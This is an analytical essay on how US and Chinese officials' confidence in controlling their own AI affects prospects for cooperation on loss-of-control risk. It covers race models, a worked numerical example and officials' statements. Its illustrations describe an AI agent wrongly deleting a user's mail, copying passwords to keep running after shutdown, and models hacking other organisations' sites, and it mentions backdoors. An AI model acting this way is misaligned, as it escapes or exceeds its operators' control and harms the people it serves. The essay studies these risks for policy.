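# National confidence in controlling one's own AI as an obstacle to cooperation between rival powers

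## Background: alignment, loss of control and the case for cooperation

National confidence in controlling one's own AI is a state's belief that its scientists and companies will keep the artificial intelligence (AI) they build under control. The belief matters most in the United States and China, which build the world's most capable AI systems and treat each other as rivals. Many researchers, and some senior officials, think that a very capable system could one day escape its developers' control and do damage far beyond the country that built it. If they are right, the two governments have a reason to work together even while they compete. But a government that trusts its own developers may think the danger comes from other countries' AI, which would give it much less reason to accept limits on its own AI development.

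### Alignment, loss of control and misuse

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations that its training did not cover. For example, an office worker might ask an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to clear an overflowing inbox by Monday. The worker wants the agent to answer the messages that need a reply and file the rest. A misaligned agent might delete every message, because it learned to aim for an empty inbox. In the easier cases it met during training, that aim coincided with what the worker wants.

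Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Suppose an AI agent on a worker's laptop starts deleting messages the worker wants to keep. If the agent stops when the worker presses the stop button, it is misaligned but still under control. If it has copied the worker's passwords to another machine and keeps deleting from there after the laptop is shut, control has been lost. Developers therefore try to give their systems the right aims and to keep some means of watching and stopping them in case the aims turn out wrong, but they can't yet guarantee either. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, starts his case for talks from the point that the leading scientists in both countries do not know how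 to keep the technology safe as it grows more powerful.

Misuse differs from loss of control because the system obeys its user and the harm comes from the user's orders, as when a fraudster has an agent write ten thousand convincing letters to pensioners. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser until 2025, makes the same distinction in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). He lists terrorists who use AI for cyberattacks or new bioweapons separately from a powerful system that pursues aims its creators never intended. A government can be confident that its laboratories' systems obey and still fear what criminals will order them to do. That confidence is therefore no obstacle to cooperation against misuse, on which American officials have put much of their emphasis in talks with Beijing.

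### Who builds frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In the United States, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the lead, while Meta, xAI, Amazon and Nvidia also build their own models. Gul (2026) points out in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China has no comparably small group of leaders. Dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Moonshot AI and the food-delivery firm Meituan. DeepSeek, the best known abroad, grew out of a side project at a hedge fund. Most Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) describes this openness as a deliberate national strategy. The leading American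 companies mostly keep their weights private.

At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are roughly half a year behind the best American ones, though the gap depends a good deal on the measure. According to the research group Epoch AI, American companies built every model at the frontier from 2023 to early 2026, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The US government's testing centre, CAISI (2026), estimated in the spring that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which overtook Anthropic's previous flagship in a ranking based on users' votes, and Axios suggested in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the American lead might have collapsed.

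Government testers found otherwise, at least for hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint British and American assessment, tested models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the strongest American models reached between 28 and 29. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, interviewed in Froman and McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), still put the gap at six to eight months. The Decoder reported that the British institute had earlier given a shorter estimate, putting open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

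Percentages make the countries look closer than this. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, gave a performance gap of 2.7%, and the state newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), gave about 3% in October. On Arena, a site where users compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, a Google model led in late November with 1527 points. The best Chinese model was 22nd with 1488, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家. That gap is also under 3%. By the usual formula for such scores, users would prefer the Google model about 56 times in 100, but most of them don't ask questions that push either model to its limit.

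The gaps between models are wider on harder tests. In October, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index to rely more on questions whose answers are not public. The top American model scored 58 on the new version, and the top Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 46. On the previous version, the best open model was only 3 points behind the leader.

The American lead may grow. A US rule that took effect on November 19 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. People familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses that access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). American companies have also become better at blocking distillation, the practice of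 training a model on a stronger model's answers. For cooperation, the exact size of the lead matters less than the fact that the United States could lose it by slowing down alone, and that China is close enough that neither country can treat the other's systems as harmless.

Private companies build AI in both countries. Sullivan stresses that in the United States many firms compete and the government does not lead development. Chinese developers raise private money too. Gordon (2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent and Meituan among Moonshot's backers, and two of Moonshot's rivals, MiniMax and Z.ai, sell shares in Hong Kong.

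The governments' powers over these firms differ more. Over four years, Chinese regulators have built a system of compulsory registration and testing for AI models, which Sheehan calls the most extensive and detailed in the world. Its early rules covered what AI wrote and spread online, and testing a model for forbidden content reveals little about whether it would resist an order to stop. The US government began later and in secret. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) describes an unpublished framework that is voluntary in name but works as a licensing system. Federal officials used export controls to keep two Anthropic models off the market for weeks, and got OpenAI to agree to a controlled release of one of its models. The framework exempts Chinese open-weight models, so they face fewer restrictions in the United States than American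 models do.

### The argument from shared interest

The case for cooperation against loss of control has three steps:

1. An AI system that escaped its operators' control would not stop at national borders.
2. Each state therefore faces the consequences of the other's failures as well as its own.
3. Both states therefore gain from precautions that they take together.

The easiest part of the argument to accept is that a loss of control could cross borders. AI systems are software, so one that can reach the internet can reach computers in any country, and it can run on rented machines far from the people who made it. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that models still inside the company had hacked other organisations' sites. Small failures like the deleted inbox do stay local, but the argument concerns systems capable of the harms the Center for American Progress fears, such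 as crippling infrastructure through cyberattacks or depriving governments of control over their own digital systems.

If failures on that scale cross borders, no country can keep itself safe through its own caution alone. Even if every American laboratory solved alignment, Americans would still be exposed to a runaway Chinese system, and the same holds in reverse. This argument for cooperation does not depend on goodwill from either side. The Center for American Progress points out that a runaway system that caused chaos across China could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, so Beijing would have a reason to talk even if it cared only about keeping that power.

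Getting from shared exposure to joint precautions is harder. Both sides benefit when a rival becomes safer, so it can make sense for a state to help its rival with safety. But each state would take some precautions anyway. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made inside each country, for its own security and regardless of what the other does. Other precautions slow down whichever state adopts them in the race. How much delay a state should accept depends not only on its exposure to the danger but also on how likely its government thinks an accident is, and in whose laboratory. The shared-interest argument is therefore strong for precautions that cause little delay, but it needs a further premise about the size and source of the risk to justify those that cause more.

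### What cooperation can mean

Proposals for cooperation range from a telephone line between rival powers to slower AI development, and they differ mainly in what each side would have to give up.

A warning channel is the least demanding form of cooperation. The Center for American Progress wants an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution makes a similar proposal in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, adding that during a crisis each government needs to know who or what is behind an attack. Without such a channel, one side could easily mistake an attack by the other's runaway system for a deliberate strike.

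The governments could also exchange knowledge. Chan suggests sharing limited examples of attempted misuse, such as attackers' prompts and patterns in their behaviour. Sheehan is more interested in sharing test methods, such as ways to check whether a model can deliberately evade its human operator's control. He admits that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. He would therefore generally share only techniques that improve safety much more than capability. One that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth passing on even to an adversary. The Center for American Progress would go further and have both countries publish their latest research on alignment and control. It thinks this could help even if only the Americans did it, because Chinese developers might build the methods into open models that are downloaded around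 the world.

Common standards require more cooperation. Chan proposes nonbinding guidelines for releasing frontier models, so that criminals cannot pick whichever country's model has the weakest safeguards. The Center for American Progress would begin with a shared definition of a "genuine security threat", a phrase it takes from Chinese state television, and a regular working group that could later discuss joint testing. Even a statement that hardly anyone would dispute can take a long time to negotiate. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi declared that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Sullivan recalls that agreeing on this took more than a year.

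Agreed limits on development would require the most sacrifice. In 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter urging the US government to support international efforts to "pace" the frontier, meaning to deliberately slow AI development so that safety work can keep up. The letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed, did not specify a method. Such a limit would need some way to catch cheating, which Sullivan considers a harder problem than in nuclear arms control because inspectors can count missiles and warheads but cannot easily tell what a given algorithm can do. Sheehan doubts that binding, enforceable agreements are possible at present and treats them as a bonus.

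### The objection

This argument assumes that each government counts its own laboratories among the possible sources of disaster. A government that trusts its own developers to keep control will expect limits on them to slow its progress, cost money and perhaps lose it the lead, while adding almost no safety. It may still fear an accident abroad, but it will look to its rival to prevent one. The Center for American Progress attributes this outlook to the Chinese leadership. It says the party probably sees the greatest danger in an American company rushing out a model under pressure from competitors and investors, and much less in its own laboratories, "which it believes it has a handle on". That is an American think tank's guess about Beijing, and one could make the same guess about Washington. If both guesses are right, each government would welcome limits on the other's laboratories but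 see little to gain from restraining its own.

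## What the belief is and how it changes a state's choice

A government that welcomes limits on its rival's laboratories and resists limits on its own is relying on four claims:

1. We will keep our AI under control.
2. They will not keep theirs under control.
3. The danger is therefore lower if we build the most powerful systems first.
4. Slowing down our own developers would not make anyone safer.

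The claims usually come together, but they don't follow from one another as neatly as the list suggests. Being first lowers the danger only if the first powerful system stops later ones from doing harm. Otherwise, a careful country could finish first and a careless country's system could still escape a year later. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this assumption explicit. It supposes that the first superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every task, can defeat a later one or prevent anyone from building it.

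A worried official, as well as a confident one, can conclude that restraint adds no safety. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe an argument for racing that they don't find sufficient. The argument is that researchers learn how to align AI mainly by working with the most capable systems available, both as objects of study and as assistants. If so, a slowdown would delay safety work too, and even a country that doubted its own laboratories would gain little by pausing them.

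### Absolute and comparative confidence

Absolute confidence is the belief that one's own side will keep its AI under control. Comparative confidence is the belief that one's own side will control its AI better than the rival will control its own.

A government can have absolute confidence without comparative confidence, or the reverse. Suppose it puts the chance of losing control at 2% for both its own AI and its rival's. It trusts its own engineers but doesn't think they are better than the other side's, so its confidence is only absolute. Another government might put the chance at 30% for its own AI and 60% for its rival's. This confidence is only comparative, since the government thinks its own laboratories could well cause a catastrophe but still thinks the world would be safer if they won.

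Comparative confidence takes more knowledge to justify. A government can send inspectors to its own laboratories, but it usually has to judge the rival's from publications, intelligence reports and general impressions of the country.

### Beliefs that resemble it

Several other beliefs also lead governments to reject limits on AI, and in a speech they can sound much the same.

A government confident in controlling its own AI accepts that AI can escape its operators but expects this to happen abroad. Someone who denies the risk thinks that no AI system could ever escape, and so will trust American and Chinese laboratories equally on this point. A demonstration that an AI system can resist its operators might change the denier's mind, while the confident government could take it as another reason to worry about its rival.

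A government may also want the lead for the power it would bring. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AI at least as capable as people in every field is feasible soon, that controlling it would let one state dominate the others, that national security depends on which state that is, and that some other state is racing or soon will be. None of the four is about which side would build it more safely. Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, adds a claim that Americans who favour racing tend to leave unstated: that it would be good for the United States to hold such power. An official could accept all five claims and still think American laboratories are dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats falling behind a rival and losing control of AI as separate dangers.

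It is easy to combine the two fears in one calculation. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes a case in which the United States is close to building superintelligence and is 90% sure that it could control it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one instead. China would then either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage, and the United States considers these outcomes equally bad. It therefore compares a 10% chance of disaster if it builds with a 20% chance if it holds back, and it builds. Because it fears a Chinese success as much as a Chinese accident, the 20% would stay the same even if Chinese engineers were the most careful in the world. The United States in this case has high absolute confidence but needs no comparative confidence.

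Expecting a rival to cheat is a judgement about its honesty, which is separate from how safely it would handle AI. A rival could be honest but careless, or it could run excellent laboratories and break every treaty it signs. The belief that AI is inevitable is about whether anyone can stop it, not who would handle it best. Developers often combine that belief with comparative confidence when they argue "better us than them", meaning that somebody will build a dangerous technology anyway, so the more careful party should build it first.

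Finally, competitors may take risks just because they are losing. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Falling behind made them more likely to choose unsafe development. A government that is behind might take similar risks even if it has little confidence in its own laboratories.

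Three invented statements show how some of these beliefs differ. One official says, "Our laboratories test every system and can shut any of them down. I can't say the same of theirs." A second says, "Whoever leads in AI will set the terms for the next hundred years, and I want it to be us." A third says, "Nobody knows how to control these machines, but if we slow down, the other side will carry on in secret."

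Only the first official has expressed the belief. The second has said nothing about safety, and the third has denied having any confidence and complained of the rival's dishonesty. To tell the three apart, one could ask what each would do if inspectors could catch every violation of an agreement. The third official should sign at once. The second would refuse any deal that put the lead at risk. The first would probably want a deal because it would limit the rival, but would try to keep the limits at home as light as possible. Real officials are harder to classify, because the same person can hold all of these views and may mention only the one that suits the audience.

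### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers serve only to show how the claims combine. Two states are racing to build a very powerful AI system. The first system to work decides what happens next, so only the winner's system can cause a catastrophe. One of the two, the confident state, puts the chance of losing control at 5% for its own system and 40% for its rival's. To keep the example simple, it cares only about avoiding a loss of control, whichever side causes it. For any policy, the risk it perceives is:

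(chance that we are first × our chance of losing control) + (chance that they are first × their chance of losing control)

If the confident state races hard, it expects an 80% chance of being first. The risk is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40% = 12%. Two thirds of that comes from the 20% chance that the rival wins.

An agreement would commit both sides to slower, more careful work. The confident state would lose part of its lead, and its chance of being first would drop to 60%. The rival's chance of losing control would fall to 10%. The confident state's own chance would stay at 5%, because it thinks its laboratories are already careful enough. The overall risk would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 10%, or 7%. So even this very confident state would be safer with an agreement, provided the rival kept it.

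If the rival signed and then raced in secret, the confident state's chance of being first would fall to 30%, and the rival's system would be as dangerous as before. The risk would rise to 0.3 × 5% + 0.7 × 40%, or 29.5%. A state that thought the rival as likely to cheat as not would average the risks of the two outcomes and get about 18%, so racing, at 12%, would look safer.

A doubtful state expects the same chances of being first and trusts its rival just as little. It puts the chance of losing control at 30% for either side in a race and 10% for a careful side. Racing therefore carries a 30% risk whoever wins. The agreement carries a 10% risk if the rival keeps it and a 24% risk if the rival cheats, for an average of 17%.

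| Policy and outcome | Risk the confident state sees | Risk the doubtful state sees |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 12% | 30% |
| Agreement, rival keeps it | 7% | 10% |
| Agreement, rival cheats | 29.5% | 24% |
| Agreement, even odds of cheating | about 18% | 17% |

The two states see almost the same risk in the agreement, but the doubtful state thinks racing is two and a half times as dangerous as the confident state does. In this example, self-confidence makes racing look much safer and the agreement only slightly worse.

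Distrust and self-confidence block the agreement only when combined. The confident state would sign if it thought the chance of cheating was below about 22%, because the agreement's average risk would then be under 12%. The doubtful state would sign even if it were certain that the rival would cheat, because its own caution would make a catastrophe less likely in the cases where it won anyway, so the risk would be 24% rather than 30%.

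The choice also flips if the confident state raises only its estimate of its own risk. At even odds of cheating, it would switch from racing to the agreement when that estimate reached about 23%. At an estimate of 20%, racing would carry a 24% risk and the agreement 25%. A state could thus believe that its own laboratories had a one-in-five chance of losing control and still prefer to race, as long as it thought restraint could not reduce that chance. If it thought, as the doubtful state does, that care would cut its own risk by two thirds, it would switch at about 12%. Whether restraint at home improves safety therefore matters a great deal, though officials may find this less natural to discuss than which country is more responsible.

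Comparative confidence alone may not block an agreement. Suppose a state puts its own risk at 30% and its rival's at 40%, and thinks that care would bring either down to 10%. Racing then gives a 32% risk, while an agreement with even odds of cheating gives about 21%. A state with only absolute confidence might instead put the risk at 5% for both sides and think that care would change neither figure. Every policy then gives 5%, so an agreement would bring no harm or benefit, and any expense or delay would be a reason to refuse it.

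All these figures assume that only the winner's system matters. If both states eventually finish and either system can escape, winning no longer protects anyone. With the confident state's original numbers, and treating the two accidents as independent, the chance that at least one system escapes is 1 − 0.95 × 0.6, or 43%, whichever state finishes first. An agreement lowers this to 14.5% if the rival keeps it and leaves it at 43% if the rival breaks it. The confident state would then give up no safety by signing, however dishonest it thought its rival. It might still refuse because it feared losing the lead, but its motive would then be power rather than safety. The discussion below the LessWrong essay reaches a similar result. If the loser's AI can also cause disaster, then above some level of risk each side does best to pause, whatever the other does.

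### What formal models of races add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race mathematically. Each team can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and teams take more risk the more they dislike a rival's success. In one version with two teams, neither knows its own ability or the other's. With one choice of settings, the chance of disaster in this version is 50% if each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and zero if each considers it half as bad.

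In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) extend this model and show that beliefs about the rival's ability matter too, since a state that thinks it is behind may take risks to catch up. Their example is the missile race of the 1950s, when the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. When the Americans learned of their mistake in 1961, they had built 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

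In both models, however, a given level of precaution produces the same safety whoever takes it. Nobody in them thinks, "We are simply better at this than they are." Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the think tank RAND, likewise assume that both countries perceive the risks in the same way. Their model is simple enough to show what happens without that assumption. Let A be the value of finishing first, B the value of finishing second, and x the chance that a country at normal speed still beats one that has sped up. If both go at normal speed, each has an even chance of winning. A country that speeds up alone therefore gains:

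(0.5 − x) × (A − B)

Each country weighs this gain against c, the harm to both countries from catastrophes that faster development may cause. If c is larger than the gain, neither country wants to be the first to end a mutual slowdown. If c is smaller, each wants to speed up whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. The second case is a prisoner's dilemma. A state confident in controlling its own AI would think that c applies to its rival's faster development and hardly at all to its own. It would then expect to gain from speeding up alone under conditions in which Abraham and colleagues would expect a slowdown to hold.

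In the LessWrong essay's model, a state that could build superintelligence while its rival paused should do so only if its chance of disaster is below W / (W + D), where W is how good winning would be and D is how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. The essay gives both sides the same chance of disaster, but each state would decide whether to break a pause based on its own estimate of the risk from its own system. The confident state, with an estimate of 5%, would break a pause even if it were sure that its rival was keeping to it, while the doubtful state, with an estimate of 30%, would not.

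Distrust and self-confidence are therefore less separate than they appear in the worked example. If a state knows that its rival is very confident in its own laboratories, it has good reason to expect cheating. A rival that believes its secret project is safe may cheat even if it is not especially dishonest.

In two models from 2026, states or firms hold back when they think the danger is great enough. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that a pause can serve each state's own interest once the perceived cost of losing control is high enough, and they stress that states act on the risk they perceive rather than the real one. They too assign both states the same chance of catastrophe when racing, 15%. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms but think their results might also apply to the United States and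 China. In their model, the danger grows as the more advanced firm's AI gets further ahead of safety research, whichever firm that is. The firms race when the danger is low, because they cannot sustain restraint. If the danger is high, the leader would rather wait for safety research to catch up, so the race does not last. At levels in between, either racing or restraint can persist, depending partly on what each firm expects of the other. By this reasoning, a government that underrates the danger from its own laboratories could keep racing at a level of real risk that should make it stop.

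### When both sides are confident

Two rivals can both be right that they would keep control of their own AI (absolute confidence), but at most one can be right that it is more careful than the other (comparative confidence).

Suppose that both states in the worked example use the confident state's numbers. Each estimates a 12% risk from racing and about 18% from the agreement, so both race. Each also gives itself an 80% chance of being first, which can't be right for both. If each is right about its own laboratories and wrong about the other's, the true risk is 5%, and both have overestimated it. If the reverse is true, the risk is 40% whoever wins, more than three times what either expected. An agreement that both kept would have reduced that risk to 10%.

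## What American and Chinese officials say about whose AI is dangerous

Hardly anyone in Washington or Beijing said publicly in 2025 and 2026 anything like what the first of the three invented officials said, that they trusted the laboratories at home but not those abroad. Some officials should sound like this if governments hold the belief that the objection attributes to them. American officials mostly played down the danger or talked about what would happen if China won the race. Chinese leaders mostly described control over AI as a duty that both countries share. Each side did accuse the other's AI of being unsafe, but usually because of censorship, spying or hacking, and seldom because a system might escape its operators.

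### American officials on American AI

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) is a strategy for beating China, and would be a natural place to say that American AI is under control. Its introduction describes a race for global dominance that is "America's to win". One of the three officials who signed it was David Sacks, a technology investor who was then President Trump's special adviser on AI.

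Yet the plan admits that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood". Engineers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer, so they find it hard to predict how a system will behave. The White House made no exception for American systems. It proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on how models work inside, how to control them and how to make them withstand attacks.

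The White House wanted this research so that the armed forces and security agencies could make fuller use of AI, since it is hard to rely on an unpredictable system where lives are at stake. This is a weaker concern than fearing that AI will escape, and the same plan promises to repeal regulations that needlessly hold developers back. Still, admitting that AI is unpredictable weakens the claim that American laboratories will keep theirs under control, because a developer who can't predict what a system will do can't be sure of controlling it.

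The subject became much more political in September 2026. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote on September 12 that humanity could lose control of AI and that companies should slow down, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. When reporters asked Trump about it the next day in Ireland, he blamed unnamed "negative forces" for bringing up "things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He also said "we can put guardrails" but did not say what they would be. On the flight home, he denied playing down the risks and predicted that AI would do far more good than harm, according to a later version of the story (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

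Trump did not say which things won't happen, or why. He may have meant that no AI could ever escape its makers, which would be denying the risk, or that American guardrails would prevent an escape, which would be expressing absolute confidence. His mention of guardrails points slightly towards the second reading. But he was answering questions between golfers' shots, and he may not have had a settled view.

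Vice President JD Vance came closer to plain denial at the end of September, when he dismissed the fear that AI could become "Skynet", the system in the *Terminator* films that takes over nuclear weapons and sends out killer robots. In the same remarks, according to IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026), he warned that powerful frontier models already pose significant cybersecurity risks. The two statements are compatible if he meant risks from misuse. It is less clear what he thinks of cases between misuse and Skynet, such as a model that breaks into a computer because that helps it finish a task.

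Two weeks earlier, Vance had told Americans that they "should not be scared" of AI (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). He accepted that AI obviously brings risks. According to the Chinese news report *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (凤凰网, 2026), he was calm about them because every new technology brings both risks and benefits. That reasoning applies to technology in general and gives no grounds for trusting American engineers more than Chinese ones.

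Leaders in Congress were more worried. Superville and Tang also quote Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, who wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", though he said nobody needed to panic. Johnson was talking about rules for American companies, so he must have thought that American AI could run away without them. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House, went further and called for slower development to protect the American people. Neither said what Congress should do.

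### American officials on Chinese AI

American policymakers talk about Chinese AI constantly, and they usually fear that it will succeed. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the economic talks with Beijing, told a business audience in New York that "the biggest risk to AI is China getting ahead of us". Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, notes that this ranked a Chinese lead above concerns about safety or lost jobs. Bessent's warning would apply even to a perfectly safe Chinese system if it were better than any American one, so it implies no judgement about how careful Chinese laboratories are.

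Vance expressed the same fear in military terms in an interview with the broadcaster Glenn Beck, which Blaze Media reported in *'Full pedal to the metal'*. He worried that AI would help China develop new weapons and make its missiles far more accurate, and he imagined Americans fighting with muskets against an enemy with modern rifles. He estimated the American lead at 12 months, perhaps two years, and thought that if China caught up, the United States might never regain its lead.

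In a speech in Paris in February 2025, Vance had instead complained that hostile foreign powers had used AI to rewrite history, watch their users and censor speech, and that some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI to strengthen their armies and intelligence services (Grabien, *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*). In all of these complaints, he assumed that the foreign AI does what its government wants. An army gains little from a missile guidance system that ignores its orders, and a censor needs a model that reliably refuses to discuss forbidden topics. If anything, then, Vance credited America's rivals with rather good control of their AI, which is the opposite of what the objection requires.

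The Action Plan treats Chinese models in much the same way. It tells government testers to check them for "alignment" with the Communist Party's talking points. It also tells them to check adversaries' AI that American companies might install for malicious behaviour, including backdoors, which are hidden features that would let an outsider get into a system or change its behaviour. A developer who can plant a backdoor and have it work on command has, again, kept control of the model.

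The White House plan even expects some dangers to appear in the United States first. It warns that frontier models may soon help people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical and biological weapons, and that because America leads, the risks in its own models are "likely to be a preview" of what its adversaries will have later. The passage is mainly about misuse, but the same reasoning would apply to loss of control. If more capable systems are harder to control, the leading country will face the problem first.

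In a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) observes that people often see China itself as the AI safety threat. That seems to fit the mood in Washington. But in the officials' statements, "safety" covers military defeat, stolen data and propaganda, and none of them predicted that a Chinese system would escape from the people who built it.

### Winning and slowing down

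There is some evidence, though it is thin, that American officials claim the danger is lower if America builds the most powerful systems first. Superville and Tang report Trump as saying that winning would help address the risks of AI, but this is their summary, and the words they quote are vaguer. He said he wanted to keep the American lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". This is about power, and he doesn't explain in the quoted remarks how winning would make a dangerous system less dangerous.

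An American victory in AI might give Washington the power to impose strict safety rules on everyone, but little in the White House's Action Plan suggests that it would want to. The White House wrote in the plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards, and a leader in that position could insist on safe ones. But it listed the rewards of leadership as economic and military benefits, and complained that many international bodies have proposed burdensome regulations.

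Officials gave several reasons for refusing to slow down. In Paris, Vance said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's transcript, *Read*. He also said that not all concerns about safety "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) noted in an approving commentary, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*. He objected that heavy regulation would protect established companies from competition and paralyse a promising technology, and the Action Plan quotes part of this objection. In September 2026 he again expressed suspicion about whom regulation would benefit, saying it was odd that AI companies were asking for it and comparing their request to a Trojan horse.

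Vance's public case against restraint rests largely on its downsides and on the motives of the people asking for it, but in May 2025 he addressed loss of control directly. In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), an interview conducted in Rome, the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could call a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of hand. Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on while America paused. His answer is close to the third invented official's complaint that the other side would continue in secret. Doubt that China would also pause was enough to make Vance hesitate, and he didn't need any special faith in American laboratories.

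Sacks, who by September 2026 was co-chairman of a White House advisory council on science and technology, did not mention China when he answered Amodei and the other company heads on social media. In a post that Superville and Tang quote, he wrote that the companies' easiest way to avoid building superintelligence was to agree not to build it. He argued that the companies set the pace, so they could slow down without the government's help. He may have meant this mainly as a taunt. If he meant it literally, he was conceding that restraint at home is possible, and he did not deny that it would make people safer. He also ignored the fact that any company that stopped alone would lose ground.

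On September 24, the day of his summit with President Xi Jinping in Washington, Trump posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times's *'Under human control'* (2026) took the post as a sign that he would stand by his opposition to guardrails, though he had said eleven days earlier that America could have them.

Bessent's language had softened. A week before the summit, when he was about to meet his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, he told Axios that the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks", according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. "Shared risks" might mean that either country's systems could escape and harm both, or equally that both countries face the same criminals. A government with complete confidence in its own laboratories could comfortably use the phrase in the second sense. Bessent also repeated that America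 was the leader in AI. In June he had claimed that the Chinese were only willing to talk because they were behind.

### What Beijing says

Chinese officials talk about controlling AI more often than American officials do, usually without saying whose AI they mean. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared AI to a car on a motorway, whose driver can't safely accelerate without knowing that the brakes work. He did not say that China's brakes already worked or that America's didn't. His comparison implies that a country benefits from restraining its own AI, which goes against the idea that restraint at home adds no safety. Ding also warned against disorderly competition between countries.

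China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after the American plan. The Chinese plan calls for risk assessments, systems for testing AI, and sharing information about threats. It names no country as the source of the danger, but a document addressed to the whole world would probably avoid doing so whatever its drafters thought.

A more revealing text is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee issued in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. It is a technical guide for companies that develop and use AI, and most of its readers are Chinese. The dangers it lists include AI that gathers resources by itself, copies itself and competes with humans for control, and one of its principles is to prevent loss of control. Regulators who thought this could happen only with American AI would have little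 reason to warn Chinese companies about it. However, officials may come to trust the companies because such guidance exists, whether or not anyone has tested it.

Xi said at the White House in September 2026 that "we have both the capability and responsibility" to manage AI and ensure that it stays under human control. The Business Times quoted the sentence on its own, in contrast with Trump's resistance to curbs. A reader could at first easily take "we" to mean China and the remark to be a clear statement of confidence.

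The "we" in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), the official English version of Xi's speech, refers to both China and the United States. The preceding sentence calls them leading nations in AI. The Chinese text, Xi's *习近平在白宫欢迎仪式上的致辞（全文）* (2026), is clearer. There, the two English sentences are a single sentence with no "we", and its subject is 中美两国 ("the two countries, China and the United States"). The translators added the pronoun when they split the sentence. Ruberry (2026), in *Xi calls for 'healthy' competition between China and US*, also understood Xi to be describing a responsibility that the countries share.

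Read correctly, Xi said that China can keep AI under human control and that America can too. The first claim expresses something like absolute confidence, although being able to do something doesn't guarantee doing it. The second contradicts comparative confidence, at least on the surface. He went on to say that competition between the two countries should be like runners catching up with one another rather than a wrestling match that one side must lose, which is very different from the view that "whoever wins AI wins".

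There are reasons not to give this generosity too much weight. Xi was a guest at an arrival ceremony, with his host standing next to him. The wording also raises China's status. In May, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun had said that the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). American officials like to stress that they are ahead. Chinese officials are responding to that claim when they describe two equal powers with equal responsibilities, and the symmetry may have more to do with status than with anyone's estimate of risk.

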